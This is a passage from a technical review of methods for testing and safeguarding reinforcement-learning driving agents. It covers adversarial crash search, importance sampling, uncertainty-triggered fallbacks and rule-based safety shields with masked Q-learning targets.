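Agents often did best when they had trained with a different type of driver from the one in the test. When the other cars in the test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the agent trained with that model earned an average reward of 26.9. Agents trained with either of the other two rule-based models or any of the three neural networks earned more.

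Agents trained among rule-based drivers also tended to do badly among the neural-network drivers, while performance dropped much less for agents moved the other way. The neural networks imitated people poorly, with crash rates between 45% and 63% in simulation, whereas the rule-based models almost never crashed. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training among such erratic drivers worked a little like training against an adversary. This benefit seems to have a limit, because agents trained among the random drivers, which crashed in over 90% of cases, performed poorly.

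This fits the result with the hostile car but does not establish that the agents became safer. The study reports reward, which also increases with speed and with keeping to the right, and gives no collision rates for the DQN agents. Training lasted only 40,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a horizon of about five steps. The tests are worth repeating with collisions counted separately, which would take little effort.

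### Searching for failures

A good agent will pass most new conditions no matter how many a developer tries, so random testing spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. A search method instead learns to cause failures. The most direct version has a second reinforcement learning agent drive a nearby car.

In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a dueling DQN to crash into a car being tested on a simulated motorway. The DQN controlled the car nearest to the tested car, choosing among 33 actions. It received a reward of 1 for crashing into the tested car and −1 if the surrounding cars hit each other. When the tested car followed standard driving formulas, its crash frequency was about one in a million in traffic modelled on real driving data and 0.286 with the trained DQN. When a reinforcement learner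 drove the tested car instead, the same DQN caused crashes in about 10% of cases without any retraining.

An adversary will readily cause crashes that no driver could have prevented, and these are of little use to a developer. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a version of the adversary that could take only actions found in the real data for that situation. In many of the remaining crashes, both cars moved into the same lane at once, which pointed to a real weakness in how the tested car checked for danger at its side. *Dynasto* (2026) describes an adversary that receives its final bonus only if the collision meets formal criteria for a valid test. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure only if a different, more reliable policy succeeds in the same situation, a simple check that works for any agent.

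Adversaries can also end up repeating a single tactic. In an early version of the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the hostile car learned to drive in circles and block the road. This would have produced many collisions with little variety, so they added reward terms to prevent it.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) notes that researchers have used it on driving policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* provides the clearest recent results, from applying it to the planning software of a commercial truck. That planner is not a value-based agent, but the method treats the planner as a black box, so it would work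 the same way on a DQN.

In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search agent tampers with the truck's measurements of where that vehicle is. The search runs as follows:

1. The search agent chooses an error, a, to add to the measured position of the nearest vehicle.
2. The truck's planner receives the false position and acts on it, and the simulator moves everything forward one step.
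3. The search agent receives a reward of log p(a), where p describes how likely each error is for a sensor that just meets its specification. Unlikely errors therefore cost more.
4. These steps repeat until the truck collides or the episode ends.
5. A collision adds nothing further. If there was none, the search agent loses α + c × d, where d is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the episode, and α and c are constants.
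6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the search agent, and the next episode begins.

The penalty in step 5 steers the search towards collisions because it is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one. The reward in step 3 favours collisions that need only believable errors. With the bell-shaped error distribution used here, an error of one standard deviation lowers the reward by 0.5 compared with no error, and an error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5. Five errors of one standard deviation therefore lower the total reward by 2.5, which is less than the reduction from a single error of three standard deviations.

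Ordinary random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The trained search agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents each. It also caused a collision in all 200 runs of two altered scenarios, where the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter.

The study also used diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates whole sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on those and repeats. Only 3.1% of runs ended in collisions, but the collisions were more varied than those caused by the stress-testing agent and involved much more likely errors. The stress-testing agent mostly repeated one pattern, and some of its errors were in the wrong direction and did not contribute to the crash. Stress testing is a faster way for a developer to learn whether the truck can fail, but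 the smaller, more plausible set of failures from diffusion-based sampling is probably more useful for deciding what to fix first.

### Whether a search beats random testing

Search methods need a fair comparison with random testing, which they have not always had. In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand reported that a tester based on Q-learning found more safety violations than random testing. The tester controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather in CARLA, with the aim of making a neural-network driver break six requirements.

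Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment 20 times on each of three routes and found that the advantage came from how the software counted collisions. For the learned tester, the simulator's collision sensors were on. For random testing, a setting had turned them off, and the program registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, which often did not happen even when they touched. With the sensors on for both, the difference vanished:

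| Average violations in four hours | Learned tester | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

This tester used a table of Q-values instead of a DQN, with a separate row for every exact combination of positions and speeds. It hardly ever encountered the same combination twice, so it learned almost nothing. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a DQN and trained it solely to make the tested car hit the car in front. The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn.

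The tester failed on the left turn because of its reward. It received a small reward at every step for being close to the tested car and a very large one for a collision. It learned to steer back towards the tested car and stay near it, which rarely led to a crash on that route. A badly chosen reward can therefore undermine a DQN used to test cars as well as one used to drive them.

Kang and colleagues compared five guided search methods with random testing on three tasks. Random testing did better than many of these methods on simple tasks, but guided search was worth the effort in CARLA. One method found the most failures, while another found the most varied ones, and retraining the agent on varied failures improved it most. The ranking of methods might differ for a value-based driver, because the driver tested in CARLA was trained with PPO and the study's only DQN controlled a car in a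 simple hill-climbing task.

It is also useful to check what counts as success in a search. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026), a DQN tester succeeded in 99.83% of episodes and random sampling in 5.17%. Success there means reaching at least one state that merits review, with or without a collision.

### From failures found to a failure rate

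The 94.6% figure measures how good the search agent was at finding collisions, not how likely the truck was to crash when someone cut in. During tuning, raising the search agent's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 96% to 3%, even though the truck and its planner stayed the same.

Importance sampling can turn such results into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. It gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of that sequence of events in ordinary conditions divided by its probability under the search. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) states the identity behind it:

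P(failure) = E_q[ 1(failure) × p(x) / q(x) ]

Here x is a sequence of events, p(x) is its ordinary probability, and q(x) is its probability under the search. The term 1(failure) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over runs produced by the search.

Suppose a hidden car emerges at the worst possible moment in one crossing out of 10,000, and the agent hits it half the time. The true collision rate is then one in 20,000. A tester makes the car emerge at that moment in half of 1,000 runs, and the agent collides in 250 of them. The raw collision rate is 25%. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

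250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

The estimate is one in 20,000, as it should be, with a standard error of about 5.5% of that value. Ordinary testing would need roughly 6.7 million crossings to be as precise.

The method fails if the search misses some way of crashing. Suppose the agent also collides once in 100,000 ordinary crossings for an unrelated reason. The 500 ordinary runs in the test would almost certainly include no such crash, and the estimate would be about a sixth too low. If one of those runs did include one, the crash would have a weight of about 2 and would alone multiply the estimate by 41.

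For an adversary that makes many decisions, the weight is a product over all its steps:

P(u₁ | s₁)/π(u₁ | s₁) × P(u₂ | s₂)/π(u₂ | s₂) × …

P(u | s) is the probability that an ordinary driver would take action u in state s, and π(u | s) is the probability that the adversary would. All other factors, including those for the behaviour of the tested car, are the same in both cases and cancel out. If an adversary always takes an action that ordinary drivers choose 5% of the time, the weight after ten steps is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

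A greedy DQN adversary is particularly unsuitable for this calculation because it always takes the same action in a given state. Every other action has a probability of zero under the search, so reweighting cannot account for the crashes those actions would cause. The crash frequency of 0.286 that Sun and colleagues measured therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate for ordinary driving from those runs alone. The adversary would have to behave like an ordinary driver some of the time, so that every kind of crash remained possible. The truck study also gives no reweighted failure rate. Its error distribution describes the worst sensor the specification allows, so even a correct calculation would give a rate for that sensor rather than the one on the truck.

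Importance sampling can save much testing if done properly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested it on a simple simulation of one car braking behind another, with a failure probability of 0.845% estimated from 100 million ordinary runs. Increasing the number of runs tenfold reduced the error nearly tenfold with importance sampling, but only about threefold with ordinary sampling. The model used to guide the sampler missed some of the failures, so it is important that a sampler also tries cases outside the areas the model identifies.

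Even a perfect calculation gives the failure rate only for the simulator's version of ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that an unbiased crash rate requires simulated drivers who behave like real ones and make dangerous mistakes as often. Because recordings of normal driving contain too few such mistakes to learn from, the method adds human errors to the simulated drivers and adjusts how often each error occurs until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash statistics. This adjustment assumes that crashes of each type increase in proportion to the errors that cause them. The assumption is reasonable when one driver's mistake is enough to cause a crash, but when two drivers must make a mistake at the same moment, doubling the error rate would produce about four times as many crashes and make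 the estimate for the tested car inaccurate.

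## Using uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop

No set of tests covers everything a vehicle will meet on the road. Developers can partly make up for this by having the agent estimate how uncertain it is about each decision. When the uncertainty is too high, a fallback policy takes over, for example by stopping a truck at the stop line.

### Random traffic and missing experience

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in traffic. For example, a car may or may not come out from behind an obstacle, and no amount of training will let the agent predict which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little experience of a situation to value it correctly, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

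An agent that plans for bad outcomes can still crash if it has too little data to recognize a hazard. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) show this in a toy driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. The agent plans from stored records that contain only a few visits to each hazardous cell. If the cells are alike, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so ten visits to one of them have a 35% chance of including no crash. An agent that uses the crash rate in its records as its estimate would then put the crash probability at zero. Even if it plans for the worst outcomes using CVaR, it drives into the hazard, because its estimates don't include a crash. When the agent instead considered every crash probability reasonably compatible with the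 records, it never crashed, however few the visits.

### How the truck's agent estimates each kind

A quantile network uses the spread between its predicted quantiles to estimate how much the return varies. During training, an error at quantile τ gets a weight of τ if the estimate was too low and 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.1, overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, so the estimate settles where about one outcome in ten is worse. The network also outputs a spread in unfamiliar states, but that spread may be wrong because the network had no training data for them.

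To estimate ignorance, Hoel and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks and measured how much they disagreed. Each record had a 50% chance of entering each network's replay buffer, so the networks learned from different data. Every network also had a fixed random part, called a prior:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Here f_k is the trainable part, p_k is the prior, whose random starting weights stay fixed, and β scales the prior. Suppose the true value in a familiar state is 4, and the scaled priors of two networks output 3 and −2. Training pushes the trainable parts towards 1 and 6, so both totals approach 4. In a state unlike any in the buffer, the trainable parts have not been trained to offset the priors, so the totals differ.

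The combined method, ensemble quantile networks, trains ten quantile networks with priors. After training, the truck takes the action with the highest average return only if that action passes two tests:

- the variance over quantiles, after averaging over networks, is below σ_a²
- the variance over networks, after averaging over quantiles, is below σ_e²

An example with two networks and two equally likely outcomes shows how this separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If both networks predict returns of −10 or 6 with equal probability, the variance over quantiles is 64 and the variance over networks is zero. If one network predicts −10 with certainty and the other predicts 6 with certainty, the variance over quantiles is zero and the variance over networks is 64.

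When either test fails, the fallback policy chooses "stop" if the truck can still stop before the intersection. Otherwise it follows the agent's choice, since braking then could leave the truck standing across the intersection. The warning is therefore useful only if it comes early enough, which at 15 metres per second means at least 37.5 metres before the line.

### Dense traffic

Hoel and colleagues tested the method at a busier version of the crossroads, where a car joined the crossing road every two seconds on average. All the agents in the table maximised the average return.

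| Agent | Thresholds | Collision rate | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile network | none | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Quantile network | σ_a = 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| Quantile network | σ_a = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Quantile network | σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Ensemble with priors | none | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Combined | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Combined | σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
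| Combined | σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Combined | σ_a = 1.5, σ_e = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Much of the improvement did not depend on an uncertainty threshold. The drop from 4.0% to 0.9% occurred with agents that did not use their uncertainty estimates when driving, so they must have learned better policies. However, training the combined method took 96 hours, compared with 12 for DQN.

The thresholds then removed the remaining collisions but added considerable time. Using both thresholds reached zero collisions with the least delay. With σ_a = 1.5, adding a limit on epistemic uncertainty cut the collision rate from 0.3% to zero and added less than two seconds, whereas tightening σ_a to 1.0 added 24 seconds. This supports the view of Hoel and colleagues that some collisions in ordinary traffic come from situations that were rare in training.

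None of the five trained agents collided in its 1,000 test episodes. Because all five drove the same episodes, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is between 0.06% and 0.3%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

Thresholds have a practical advantage over training with CVaR because developers can adjust them without retraining. They also did slightly better in this test. A quantile network trained on the worst tenth of outcomes had the same 0.2% collision rate as the ordinary network with a threshold of σ_a = 2.0, but took 45.0 seconds to cross, compared with 39.2 seconds for the ordinary network.

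However, variance is a crude measure of danger. If crossing is worth 6 and a collision −10, the limit of σ_a = 2.0 is reached at a collision probability of about 1.6%, which is sensible. But suppose the truck will certainly cross safely, in either ten or thirty seconds with equal probability. The returns are then 6.0 and 2.1, and their variance of 3.7 exceeds the limits for σ_a = 1.5 and 1.0. Under either limit, the truck would stop only because its crossing time is uncertain, which could explain some of the very long crossing times. Only collisions and near misses give negative returns under this reward, so limiting the estimated probability of a negative return would avoid the problem.

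### Cars faster than any in training

The ensemble is mainly meant to detect situations outside the training data. In the test with crossing cars at up to 25 metres per second, Hoel and colleagues started the truck near the junction with a clear view, so hidden cars did not affect the results. A strict enough limit on disagreement kept collisions close to zero, although more episodes timed out. With this limit, the truck stopped for the car approaching at 23 metres per second that it had previously pulled out in front of. With too few networks or weak priors, the disagreement was too small to give a reliable warning.

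An earlier study by Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, used a similar ensemble for a car that chose four times a second whether to go, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. The car rejected any action whose coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean, exceeded 0.2. If no action passed, it gave way with hard braking. The threshold prevented every collision in ordinary test traffic, and most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second instead of the 8 to 12 used in training. The car also used the fallback more often as speeds rose, as expected if the coefficient of variation is a useful measure of unfamiliarity.

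The result in ordinary traffic is weaker than it appears, because Hoel and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 after finding that 99% of chosen actions in the test episodes had a coefficient of variation below 0.15, then applied it to those same 100 episodes. The coefficient of variation is also poorly suited to Q-values, which can be close to zero or negative. When the mean is near zero, a trivial disagreement produces a very large ratio. When the mean is negative, so is the ratio, which therefore falls below any positive limit. The later study uses the variance, which has neither problem.

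Both studies changed only the speed of other cars, which is one of the networks' inputs, so a car at 23 metres per second gives them a value they have never received. If an aggressive driver looks ordinary until the last second, the inputs are familiar, and there is little reason to expect the networks' outputs to diverge in time.

### Altered traffic without an estimate of ignorance

*Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested how quantile networks cope with altered traffic when they have no ensemble and no fallback. Toadere trained agents on a simulated three-lane highway. QR-DQN is a quantile network with a fixed set of quantiles, here 50. Two cautious versions chose actions by averaging only the lowest quantiles, 40% of them in one version and 10% in the other. The table shows the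 percentage of episodes with a collision, averaged over five seeds with 1,000 episodes each.

| Test | DQN | QR-DQN | Lowest 40% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes, as in training | 20.4 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Four lanes | 20.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Six lanes | 20.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Aggressive drivers | 24.5 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 13.0 |
| Traffic 1.5 times as dense | 81.4 | 86.8 | 83.9 | 84.6 |

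QR-DQN did much better than DQN when the road had more lanes, but no better among aggressive drivers. In dense traffic, every agent crashed in more than four out of five episodes. DQN crashed least often, though the differences between agents are small compared with the variation between seeds. Looking at the worst predicted outcomes helped in most settings but hardly at all in dense traffic. That fits the toy example from Löhr and colleagues, in which planning for the worst predicted outcome is little use if the predictions are wrong. Toadere suspects insufficient training, which is also plausible after only 50,000 steps.

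The thesis describes changing how the agent picks actions but not changing its training targets. The learned returns may therefore still be those of an agent that maximises the average return, a mismatch that Hoel and colleagues warned can lead to arbitrary decisions.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 1.5 has no fixed meaning, because the variances scale with the reward. Developers have to choose the threshold from data, and it will depend on which data they use.

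Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, stopped the car whenever the variance among its worse outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile seen in validation. With this threshold, the car stops at roughly one decision in ten in ordinary traffic, but the threshold does not determine how many dangers it avoids. In CARLA, their best agent's success rate at unseen intersections was 73.5% without stopping and 76% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version that measured disagreement differently had a success rate of 71% with stopping, compared with 72.6% for one of its settings without stopping.

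*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity networks, instead sets the uncertainty threshold from critical states. It finds these by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy on states held back from training and looking for critical ones where the trained policy does worse. The designer then chooses what share of them the fallback may miss. With 200 critical states and a permitted share of 5%, the threshold is about the tenth-lowest uncertainty among them. A driving developer could do the same with states from which the agent goes on to have an avoidable crash. A worthless uncertainty estimate would be easy to spot, because catching 95% of the critical states would mean stopping in about 95% of the others too.

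### Uses other than stopping

Abouelazm and colleagues mainly used the estimates during training. Their agent, an ensemble of quantile networks, handed control to CARLA's built-in driver for five steps whenever either kind of uncertainty was high compared with its recent values, then drove without help for at least five steps. With this help available for half of training, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 73.5% in fairly dense traffic and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest. Help for one step at a time made little difference, and the agent did worse with help available for three-quarters of training than with none. The built-in driver has access to the exact state of every vehicle, so this kind of training is practical only in simulation.

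Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, object that fallback thresholds depend on the scenario and are set by hand. Their method uses the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty to adjust a safety filter that corrects the car's steering and acceleration. The filter is looser than normal while uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, and tightens above it. In dense left turns, 7.9% of episodes with this filter ended in a collision or another violation, compared with 15.5% without it. With a filter of fixed strictness, the rate was only 3.4%, but the car froze in 88% of episodes.

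This agent is an actor-critic, so the numbers don't transfer directly to DQN. The design is also risky because the filter is loosest when the agent is confident, even if the agent is wrong. The method therefore depends even more on accurate uncertainty estimates than a simple stopping rule does.

### Checking predicted risks by repeated simulation

A low collision rate does not prove that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) includes a small example in which the predicted range of returns collapsed while the predicted average stayed reasonable. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted average return would drive just as well with such a network as with one that predicted the range correctly.

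In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) checked the predicted ranges directly. The study covers three methods: QR-DQN, C51 (which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns) and the implicit quantile network that the truck uses. Prasad trained 33 agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix.

The audit looks for states where two actions differ in risk as well as in average return. Suppose waiting returns 3 for certain, while going returns 0 or 8 with equal probability. The matching quantiles differ by 3 and 5, an average of 4, and the mean returns differ by 1, so the excess gap is 4 − 1 = 3. If going returned 5 or 8 instead, it would be better in every case and the excess gap would be zero. A positive gap means that a cautious agent and one that maximises average return could reasonably choose differently.

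For each trained agent, the audit runs as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and collect 2,000 different states.
2. In each state, calculate the predicted excess gap between the two actions with the highest average returns.
3. Rank the states by this gap and pick 49 from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
4. Restore a saved copy of the game, force one of the two actions, and let the agent play on to the end. Do this 2,000 times for each action.
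5. Calculate the excess gap from the returns that actually occurred.
6. Count the prediction as refuted if it is larger than the simulated gap could plausibly be, given the number of simulations.
7. Count a risk difference as confirmed if the simulated gap is larger than the gap that chance produces between two halves of the returns from a single action.

Both tests correct for checking many states at once. The table shows the percentage of predictions refuted in the top 2% of the ranking.

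| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| Implicit quantile network | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit did not confirm a risk difference in any of the 1,617 states. In some Breakout states, the player had already missed the ball and every possible future gave the same return, yet the network predicted a sizeable difference in risk. When Prasad randomly reassigned QR-DQN's predictions to other states, the audit refuted 81% of the largest ones, compared with 79% for the real assignment. The networks did no better than chance at locating risk. More training didn't help. On Breakout, the share of predictions refuted stayed between 81% and 88% while the score nearly doubled.

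To test whether the audit can detect real risk, Prasad built a corridor where each step offers a choice between a certain reward and a fair gamble with the same average. The audit confirmed 97% of the differences there, and the predicted and actual gaps had a correlation of 0.92. So these networks can learn risk when it is plainly visible, and the audit can find it.

Choosing actions based on the predictions had mixed results. Among the highest-ranked states where one action was clearly safer, choosing by QR-DQN's worst 10% of outcomes picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% when choosing by the average. In Seaquest, choosing by the worst 10% picked the safer action only 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the average, so ignoring the risk estimates would have been safer. Training with CVaR did not fix the problem. Averaging five networks helped somewhat,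 but 57% to 98% of the largest predictions were still refuted.

### What the audit implies for driving

These findings do not overturn the truck results. Hoel and colleagues measured collisions, which fell. Their stopping rule also uses the variance of a single action, while the audit tests differences between two actions. Prasad averaged the ensemble's predictions and never tested whether disagreement between networks is a sign of ignorance, which the truck relies on in unfamiliar traffic.

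The task also matters, because skilled play in these small games seems to involve few real choices between a safe and a risky action, whereas a blind junction resembles the corridor with the gambles. If going is worth 6 with 90% probability and −10 otherwise, and waiting is worth 3 for certain, the true excess gap is 2.6. The audit could detect gaps as small as about 0.07 in the games. The threshold would be higher for the truck because its returns vary more, but a gap of 2.6 should still be easy to detect.

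The audit raises the question of whether the variance identifies dangerous moments. Collision rates alone can't answer it, because a truck that stops more often will crash less even if it stops at the wrong moments. The best evidence that the variance does identify them comes from the mildest threshold in dense traffic, which cut the quantile network's collisions from 1.7% to 0.9% and added only about half a second to the average crossing. Random stops would have had to interrupt many harmless crossings to prevent that many crashes. So the variance probably does identify dangerous moments in this simulator, whether or not its size is right. The evidence is weaker for the strictest thresholds, which roughly doubled the crossing time.

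### Running the audit on a driving agent

A developer with a simulator can audit the policy directly by testing all three of the truck's actions in each state and recording collisions as well as returns. With 49 states and 2,000 simulations per action, the audit takes 294,000 short drives. At 20 to 30 steps per drive, it needs two to three times as many steps as the truck's training, which is practical for a final candidate.

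Two errors gave Prasad convincing but wrong results along the way, and both could easily happen with a driving simulator:

- **Copied random numbers.** Saving a copy of the simulator usually saves its random number generator too. Every "random" continuation then replays the same future, the true risk appears to be zero, and the audit refutes every predicted risk. Each restored copy needs a new random seed.
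- **Gaps produced by chance.** Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the simulated gap is always above zero. With 200 simulations per action, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 "confirmed" two-thirds of the predictions, all of them noise. The cut-off has to come from comparing samples of the same action, at the sample size actually used.

A saved copy of the crossroads fixes whether there is a car behind the obstacle, but the agent can't see this and has to allow for both possibilities. Repeated runs from one copy would therefore make a correct estimate of the risk look wrong. Prasad used copies from up to 16 visits to the same state, but a truck hardly ever meets exactly the same positions and speeds twice. The developer would instead have to resample the hidden cars, and the intentions of the visible ones, from the traffic model before each run, keeping only combinations that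 match what the agent can see.

The same simulations can test the ensemble. They give the true average return of each action, so the developer can check whether the Q-values have larger errors where the networks disagree more, both in ordinary traffic and under changes such as faster cars or aggressive drivers.

The stopping rule needs one more comparison, with a version that triggers the fallback equally often but at random moments. If the uncertainty-based rule doesn't prevent clearly more collisions for the same crossing time, the estimates add nothing, and a fixed instruction to approach junctions slowly would be simpler and easier to check.

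## Adding rule-based safety checks

A safety layer (also called a shield or an action mask) checks every action against fixed rules outside the network, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and blocks actions that break them. A fallback triggered by uncertainty, by contrast, relies on the network's own estimates, which may be wrong.

### What happens at each decision

Suppose the truck is driving at 12 metres per second, 38 metres from a stationary car, and chooses an action once a second. The rule allows an action only if the truck can still stop in time afterwards by braking at 3 metres per second squared.

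1. The network estimates a value for each action, say 3.1 for "stop", 4.0 for "cruise" and 4.6 for "go".
2. The safety layer predicts where each action would leave the truck one second later. After "go" it would be 25.5 metres from the car at 13 metres per second. After "cruise" it would be 26 metres away at 12 metres per second.
3. The layer removes every action that breaks the rule. The truck needs 28.2 metres to stop from 13 metres per second but only 24 from 12, so "go" drops out.
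4. The truck takes the highest-valued action that remains, which is "cruise".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for this check. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. A shield behind the agent replaces its choice only when that choice is unsafe, so it also works with a network that has already been trained. If the agent passes its full ranking of actions to the second shield, which then picks the highest-ranked safe one, a greedy DQN takes the same action with either shield.

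### Time to collision and safe distance

The simplest common rule sets a minimum time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. With a limit of 2.5 seconds, a truck approaching a stationary car at 15 metres per second needs a gap of at least 37.5 metres, which is exactly its stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, the required gap is only 50 metres, although the truck needs 67 to stop. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, any gap satisfies the rule because the gap is not closing.

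Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with this by assuming that the car in front may brake hard at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The first of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind, which requires a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front vehicle brakes at b_max at most. (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) prints the same formula but describes a as the front vehicle's acceleration. It has to be the rear vehicle's, because it adds to the rear vehicle's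 speed.)

For the truck, a is 1 and b_min is 3 metres per second squared. Suppose its response time is one second and the car in front can brake at 8. If both are driving at 15 metres per second, the safe distance is

15 + 0.5 + 16²/6 − 15²/16 = 44.1 metres

| Speed of the car in front | Smallest gap with a 2.5 s time-to-collision limit | Smallest gap with RSS |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | none | 44.1 m |
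| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 51.9 m |
| 0 m/s | 37.5 m | 58.2 m |

At a safe distance, a vehicle may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that once the distance is too short, the vehicle must make the RSS "proper response" within the response time, which means braking when it is following another vehicle. If the rule were used as an action mask for the truck, it would therefore leave only "stop" available whenever the gap was below the safe distance.

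### A trap in the training target

Blocking an action while driving does not remove it from training. The ordinary DQN target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions

If the safety layer would block the highest-valued of those actions, the network learns a value that the agent can never obtain. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, changed the target to

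r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions that the rules allow

They illustrate the difference with a small decision tree, adapted here to driving. A car chooses between two lanes. In the left lane, it must later choose between squeezing into a short gap, for a reward of 3, and waiting behind a lorry, for a reward of 1. The right lane gives a reward of 2. The rules forbid squeezing into the gap. All other rewards are zero and there is no discounting.

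| | Ordinary target | Masked target |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of the left lane | 3 | 1 |
| Learned value of the right lane | 2 | 2 |
| Lane the car chooses | left | right |
| Return it then receives | 1 | 2 |

With the ordinary target, the car moves left because of the gap, and the safety layer then makes it wait behind the lorry. Both cars obey the rules, so counting collisions would not reveal the mistake.

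This problem is worse if the safety layer is also active during training. The agent then never tries the blocked actions, so the replay buffer contains no records that could correct their estimated values.

Correcting the target takes little code. For each record in the batch, the program finds the actions permitted in the next state and ignores all others when computing the target. In double DQN, the mask has to apply when the current network selects the next action. The mistake appears in published work. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) masks the agent's choice of action, but the target in its printed algorithm takes the maximum over all actions.

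Kalweit and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated motorway, where a DQN chose whether to keep its lane or move left or right. The rules required it to keep safe gaps, keep right and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 stored steps. The agent with the masked target obeyed every rule and drove close to its desired speed. The agent whose actions were masked only after training never changed lanes in any of ten training runs, possibly because it had learned to expect unrestricted lane changes later, which made changing now seem hardly better than waiting.

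The masked target also worked when the agent was trained on about 20,000 steps recorded from human drivers on German motorways. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent did about as well as the one trained on simulated data, though the gap was larger with 50 or more vehicles.

### During training or only afterwards

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also supports training with the safety layer in place. It compared the two approaches on several control problems, including cruise control. Agents trained with the shield performed better because they learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. An agent trained without it may rely on a strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting.

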